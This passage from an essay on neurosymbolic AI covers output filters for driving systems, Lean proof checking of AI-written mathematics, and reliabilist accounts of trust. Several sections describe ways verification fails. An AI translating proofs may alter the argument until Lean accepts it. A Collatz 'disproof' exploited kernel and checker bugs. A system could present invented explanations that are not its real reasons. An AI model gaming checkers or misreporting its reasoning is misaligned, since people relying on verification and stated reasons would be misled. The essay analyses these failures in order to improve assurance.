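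Many misreadings do no harm. If 1 per cent of steps are misread and only one misreading in 20 makes the shield permit an unsafe action, the chance of at least one such action in 100 steps is about 5 per cent. Misreadings are also rarely independent, because fog that hides a pedestrian from a camera in one frame will probably hide the same pedestrian in the next. Suppose 100 journeys of 100 steps each contain 100 misread steps in total. If the misreadings are independent, about 63 of the journeys will contain at least one. If they all fall in one foggy journey, the other 99 will have none, but the shield will be useless throughout the foggy one. The error rate per step is 1 per cent in both cases, so a developer who quotes only that figure leaves out how the errors are spread across journeys, which passengers would want to know.

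Engineers can sometimes write rules that allow for the error. If the tank's sensor is always accurate to within 5 litres, a shield that forbids opening the valve at any reading above 88 litres restores the guarantee. A similar margin is much harder to find for a camera system that mistakes a pedestrian for a shadow, because that error is not a numerical amount.

### Proofs that a program can check

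One could reply that it doesn't matter whether the cognition is classical when a program can check the outputs. If the check is complete, it makes no difference whether an answer came from reasoning, pattern-matching or luck.

Mathematics provides the best test of this argument. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. A small program called the kernel checks each proof and accepts it only if every step follows. A network that writes Lean proofs for the kernel to check is therefore a reject-and-retry system.

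In November 2026 Alpöge published an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how the prime numbers are spaced. Breitner (2026) recounts in *Riemann con leche* that the people who rushed to check the proof used a checker he had just created. They didn't need to know how the AI had found the proof, or whether anything inside the AI resembled a mathematician's reasoning.

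This filter achieves far more than the one on the driving videos because its rules determine which outputs are correct. The 243 driving rules permit just under five million combinations of labels, nearly all of them wrong for any given scene. Given a statement, Lean accepts only proofs of it, and any proof will do. An output is therefore correct exactly when it obeys the rules, provided that the statement is the one mathematicians had in mind. No comparable program exists for the driving videos, because it would have to determine what was actually on the road.

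On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 open problems. The release contained both checked and unchecked work, and the company withdrew three of the manuscripts a day later. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on.

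Lean had not checked any of the three withdrawn papers, which came with no Lean code. About 45 per cent of the 722 came with some, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean.

The three withdrawals are weak evidence that the checked papers are more reliable than the unchecked ones, because all three come from a single error. About 55 per cent of the papers had no Lean code, so an error that occurred at random would more likely than not have been in one of those. The good reason to trust the checked papers is that the kernel rejects any step that does not follow, including one that depends on a wrong sign.

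Even a paper described as "checked in Lean" can have a main result that was never checked. Of 290 theorems in the release that have Lean code, Xena counts about 38 whose code does not state the paper's main result. One paper settles Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the accompanying code proves only the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved more than this, but a reader who saw "Lean" beside the title could easily have assumed that it did.

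### When the written rules are wrong

Even when the code states the main result, somebody has to check that it does so correctly. According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Xena gives a short Lean version that looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

That mistake would be noticed quickly, since the kernel would reject every attempted proof. A mistake in the other direction is more dangerous. If someone added the condition that a, b and c are all odd, the statement would be trivially true, because the sum of two odd numbers is even. Lean would accept a proof of a few lines, labelled with the name of a theorem that took mathematicians more than 350 years to prove.

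How much this matters depends on how much a person has to read. One October result, since overtaken by the November proof, was that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Its Lean statement is nine lines long and uses the standard library's own definition of the function, so Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, see little room for rigging. At the other extreme, the company Axiom has formalised the proof of the classification of finite simple groups. The theorem's statement rests on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena knows of nobody who claims to have checked all the relevant ones. The strongest evidence that the definitions are right is that Axiom's system proved the theorem from them.

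A proof can be any length. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem came to 13 million lines, and nobody has to read them to believe the result. Once a proof has been checked, readers have to trust the statement it proves rather than the long argument, which is a large gain when the statement is short.

The specifications of ordinary filters go wrong in the same ways. One of the driving rules requires anything crossing to be a pedestrian or a cyclist. If a deer crosses the road, the filter must either call it one of those or delete the label "crossing", and either change would make a correct observation worse. This could not happen in the invented example of 1,000 answers, where the rules were assumed to be true.

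A fully classical program would do no better with a bad rule. Cyc, which Doug Lenat started in 1984, has an engine that draws conclusions from more than 25 million hand-written axioms of common sense. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?*, first published in *Nature*, gives some of its premises: daughters are children, parents love their children, and seeing someone you love makes you smile. It follows that seeing your daughter will make you smile. The inference is valid, but some people don't love their children, and those who do don't always smile when they see them. The roboticist Leslie Kaelbling, quoted in the article, thinks that when a subject has many exceptions, symbols improve generalisation but reduce accuracy. She calls the attempt to turn common sense into mathematics "almost surely a bad idea".

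### Reading the symbolic part

Advocates also argue that neurosymbolic systems can be trusted because people can read the symbolic part. Brandon Colelough, a computer scientist who tracks the field, argues in the Scientific American article that symbolic AI is transparent to humans and so avoids the "black box" problem that makes networks hard to trust. He thinks this could make hybrids useful in medical and military decisions.

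The argument is strong for a filter. At a minute each, an engineer could read all 243 driving rules in about four hours, notice that one doesn't account for deer, and fix it without retraining anything. No one can do that with a network's weights. After an accident, an investigator could also identify which rule changed the system's answer.

The 243 rules are easy to read, but their consequences are harder to see because the rules permit five million combinations. Readable symbols can also be wrong in ways that readers miss at first. Scientific American describes an experiment in which Marcus and Lenat asked GPT-3, an early language model, to translate a question about touching a blue object in Paris into Cyc's formal language. The output amazed the Cyc team until they looked more closely and found, among other errors, that it represented the date as touching the blue object.

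Lappin doubts that injecting symbols into a neural network makes it more transparent. He points out that such a network still uses non-linear functions, so each layer's output is still not a simple combination of meaningful parts. Experiments by McCoy and colleagues weaken this argument, because they found structured, editable vectors in networks full of such functions. But the researchers needed a separate method to find that structure, and injected rules played no part in it, so Lappin still has reason to doubt. He thinks federative systems offer a better route to transparency. A filter added after training is separate from the network in the same way, so the filter is easy to inspect but the network is as opaque as before.

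A filter therefore gives only limited support to the claim that the system's stated reasons are its real ones. A log entry such as "removed 'green light' because 'red light' had the higher score" accurately describes what the filter did, but it does not explain the network's scores. If the network has learnt a reasoning shortcut and labels pedestrians as red lights, the system will report that it stopped for a red light when it stopped for a pedestrian. Similarly, a token mask based on a grammar can force a language model to fill in a field called "reason", but it cannot ensure that the text in the field influenced the decision.

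A classical system is in a better position to report its reasoning accurately. *Symbols and Neurons*, by Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano, mentions MYCIN, an early medical program that could show which rules had led to its diagnosis. The display was accurate because those rules had produced the diagnosis. Classical cognition makes such reports possible but doesn't guarantee them, since a system could reason in explicit steps and have a separate component that invents a more appealing explanation for the user.

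A checked proof can also differ from the stated reasons. OpenAI published a written proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up, along with a Lean version. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. An AI that translates a proof into Lean succeeds when Lean accepts the result, so it may change the argument to get it accepted. The kernel's check then supports only the Lean argument, not the one people read. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that translating mathematical prose faithfully is, in general, harder than any computational problem, because prose is ambiguous. That result concerns arbitrary texts, so a mathematician can still compare nine lines of Lean with a sentence in a paper.

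Whether readable rules help people judge a system is a separate empirical question that researchers have rarely tested. Stan and colleagues reviewed 273 studies of symbolic methods for explaining deep networks, 123 of them hybrids. They found few studies with human subjects and wide variation in evaluation methods.

### Where no rule applies

Suppose a police officer waves traffic through a red light. If no rule covers this situation, the filter has no effect, and the car's behaviour depends on what the network learnt in training. If a rule requires the car to stop at every red light, the filter wrongly stops the car.

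Classical cognition would help up to a point. A system with constituents for the officer, the light and overruling could represent the thought that the officer overrules the light, even if it had never encountered that combination. But it could equally represent the thought that the light overrules the officer, and systematicity doesn't determine which is right.

The older ideal of thought as a consistent and principled whole, which Queloz wants to revive, is more useful here. He treats explainability as only one facet of that ideal. An earlier draft, *Beyond Interpretability and Explainability*, adds that the users of AI, as opposed to its developers, need systematic thought in this sense.

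The example of the officer suggests why explanation and systematic thought are linked. If a system explains that it passed a red light because an officer waved it through, the explanation commits it to obeying other officers in similar cases, and to stopping at red lights when nobody is waving. A passenger can rely on the explanation only if the system keeps those commitments. If its behaviour in similar cases is unrelated to the reasons it gave, its explanations don't help predict what it will do next.

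An ordinary filter can't make a system treat similar cases alike, because it checks one answer at a time. The system could obey an officer on Monday, ignore one in a similar case on Tuesday, and satisfy every rule on both days. A filter that remembered earlier decisions could catch the conflict, but engineers would first have to write rules about which cases count as similar. Even a systematic body of thought wouldn't be enough to make the system trustworthy, since it could apply bad principles consistently.

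Queloz holds that the purposes for which people systematise thought should determine how systematic an AI model needs to be, and when. By that standard, a program that decides who receives benefits would need to be much more consistent than one that suggests films.

A filter comes furthest from supporting the claim that the system understands the road. A program that deletes "red light" whenever "green light" scores higher does not know what a light is. If Fodor and Pylyshyn are right, humanlike thought requires constituent structure, but their tape machine shows that such structure isn't enough for understanding, since the machine infers A from "A and B" without any idea what A is about. The network may understand something about roads, but adding or removing the filter is no evidence either way.

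### Judging the process as a whole

The argument over inspection assumes that trust depends on seeing how a system reaches its answers. Reliabilists in the philosophy of knowledge hold instead that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, even if nobody can explain how the process works. In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) applied this idea to computer simulations, whose calculations are often too complex for anyone to follow. They based reliability on verification and validation, robustness tests, a history of successes and failures, and expert knowledge.

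Durán (2025) extends the account to machine learning in *Beyond transparency*. He holds that someone is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if the algorithm is reliable, meaning that it produces true outputs most of the time. Reliability here covers what the algorithm would do over a suitable range of cases, as well as its past record.

For a filtered system, the process includes the sensors, the network, the specification and the filter. A reliabilist can credit the filter whether or not it is part of the thinking system, just as a proofreader can make a publisher's books more reliable without taking part in the novelist's thinking. The filter deserves credit for raising reliability from 80 to 87 per cent in the example of 1,000 answers.

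But that figure depends on which cases one counts. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 answers concerned driving at night, and 60 of the 130 errors were among them. The system would then be right 92 per cent of the time by day and 40 per cent at night, and the overall rate of 87 per cent would describe neither. Philosophers call this the generality problem. Every answer comes from many processes at once, some broader than others, and these can differ greatly in reliability. A reliabilist also has to decide how often "most of the time" is, since a rate of 87 per cent would be good for weather forecasts but far too low for brakes.

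Durán argues that accuracy is evidence of reliability only alongside other indicators, such as sound scientific practice and a community of experts able to reject a bad result. In 2016 Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a network on more than 1,850 photographs of faces to separate criminals from non-criminals. It scored 0.954 on a standard measure of how well a classifier separates two groups, where 1 is perfect. When they retrained it with random labels, its accuracy dropped to 48 per cent, which they took as a sign that the original result was sound. Durán replies that no score would justify believing that a person is a criminal because of their face.

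This network's engineers could add a filter enforcing the rule that nobody is both a criminal and a non-criminal. Every output would then satisfy the rule, but the outputs would be no better justified than before.

Durán thinks that transparency would not help either, because the functions that produced an output cannot also justify it without circularity. That seems too strong, because inspection can show that a system doesn't deserve trust even when it cannot establish that the system is trustworthy. Durán allows in a footnote that an explanation might show that the network was ignoring the scientifically relevant features of the photographs.

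The proof-checking process includes the kernel, and kernels can have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if one repeatedly halves it when it is even and triples it and adds one when it is odd. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the disproof was invalid. It exploited a missing check in the kernel, which is an entirely classical program.

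Lean's users guard against such bugs by running a second, independent checker. If two checkers each missed one false proof in 1,000, and their mistakes were independent, only one false proof in a million would get past both. But Kumar's file also passed a week-old version of the main external checker, because it combined the kernel's bug with an unrelated bug in that checker. Independence is a poor assumption when something is searching for proofs that pass, as a network does when it tries again until a filter accepts its answer. Breitner has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit Lean's bugs unless someone asked it to.

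Lean's developers fixed the bug an hour after receiving a report that isolated it. According to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026), they have since added a checker with a machine-checked proof that it will never accept a proof of a contradiction. The AI model Claude wrote the checker and the proof under Breitner's close supervision. Bugs in the software that compiles and runs the checker remain a risk, so the developers also provide a version in another programming language. These are reliability indicators of the kind Durán describes, and very few output filters have anything like them.

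### What a careful developer can say

Developers of AI mathematics already publish notices that could serve as examples. OpenAI's notice on its October manuscripts, which *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) reproduces in part, warned that some of the results without Lean proofs "could have issues". The notice on Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a collection of research papers that AI has translated into Lean, is more exact, since it says that Lean's kernel has checked the proofs but that people still need to verify whether the formal statements match the originals.

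The developer of a filter can use the distinction Mättas and colleagues make between soft, enforced and certified constraints. A semantic loss is a soft constraint, while a token mask enforces its grammar. A developer should reserve "certified" for cases with a proof or a formal check, and state what it covers. Mättas and colleagues also distinguish "grounded" from "guaranteed", since a system that looks up its sources can still misreport them. Stan and colleagues recommend publishing rates of constraint satisfaction alongside accuracy, which would keep readers from mistaking a fall in violations for an equal fall in errors.

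For a driving system with the invented figures used above, a defensible statement might run as follows:

If the filter's software works correctly, every set of labels it releases satisfies the 243 rules in the attached specification, which do not cover animals or police officers. In a test of 1,000 answers, the filter reduced the number of wrong answers from 200 to 130. By day, 92 per cent of answers were right, but at night only 40 per cent were, so nobody should rely on the system then. Of the 120 answers the filter changed, 50 were still wrong, so the system marks every changed answer. The log records which rule caused each change, but not why the network proposed the original labels. The tests did not cover whether the network's internal concepts match their names.

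The statement leaves out the words "reasons", "understands" and "trustworthy", and a buyer can check every sentence in it. If the company replaces the network and keeps the filter, the first paragraph will still be true, but the company will have to rerun the tests before repeating the figures in the second.
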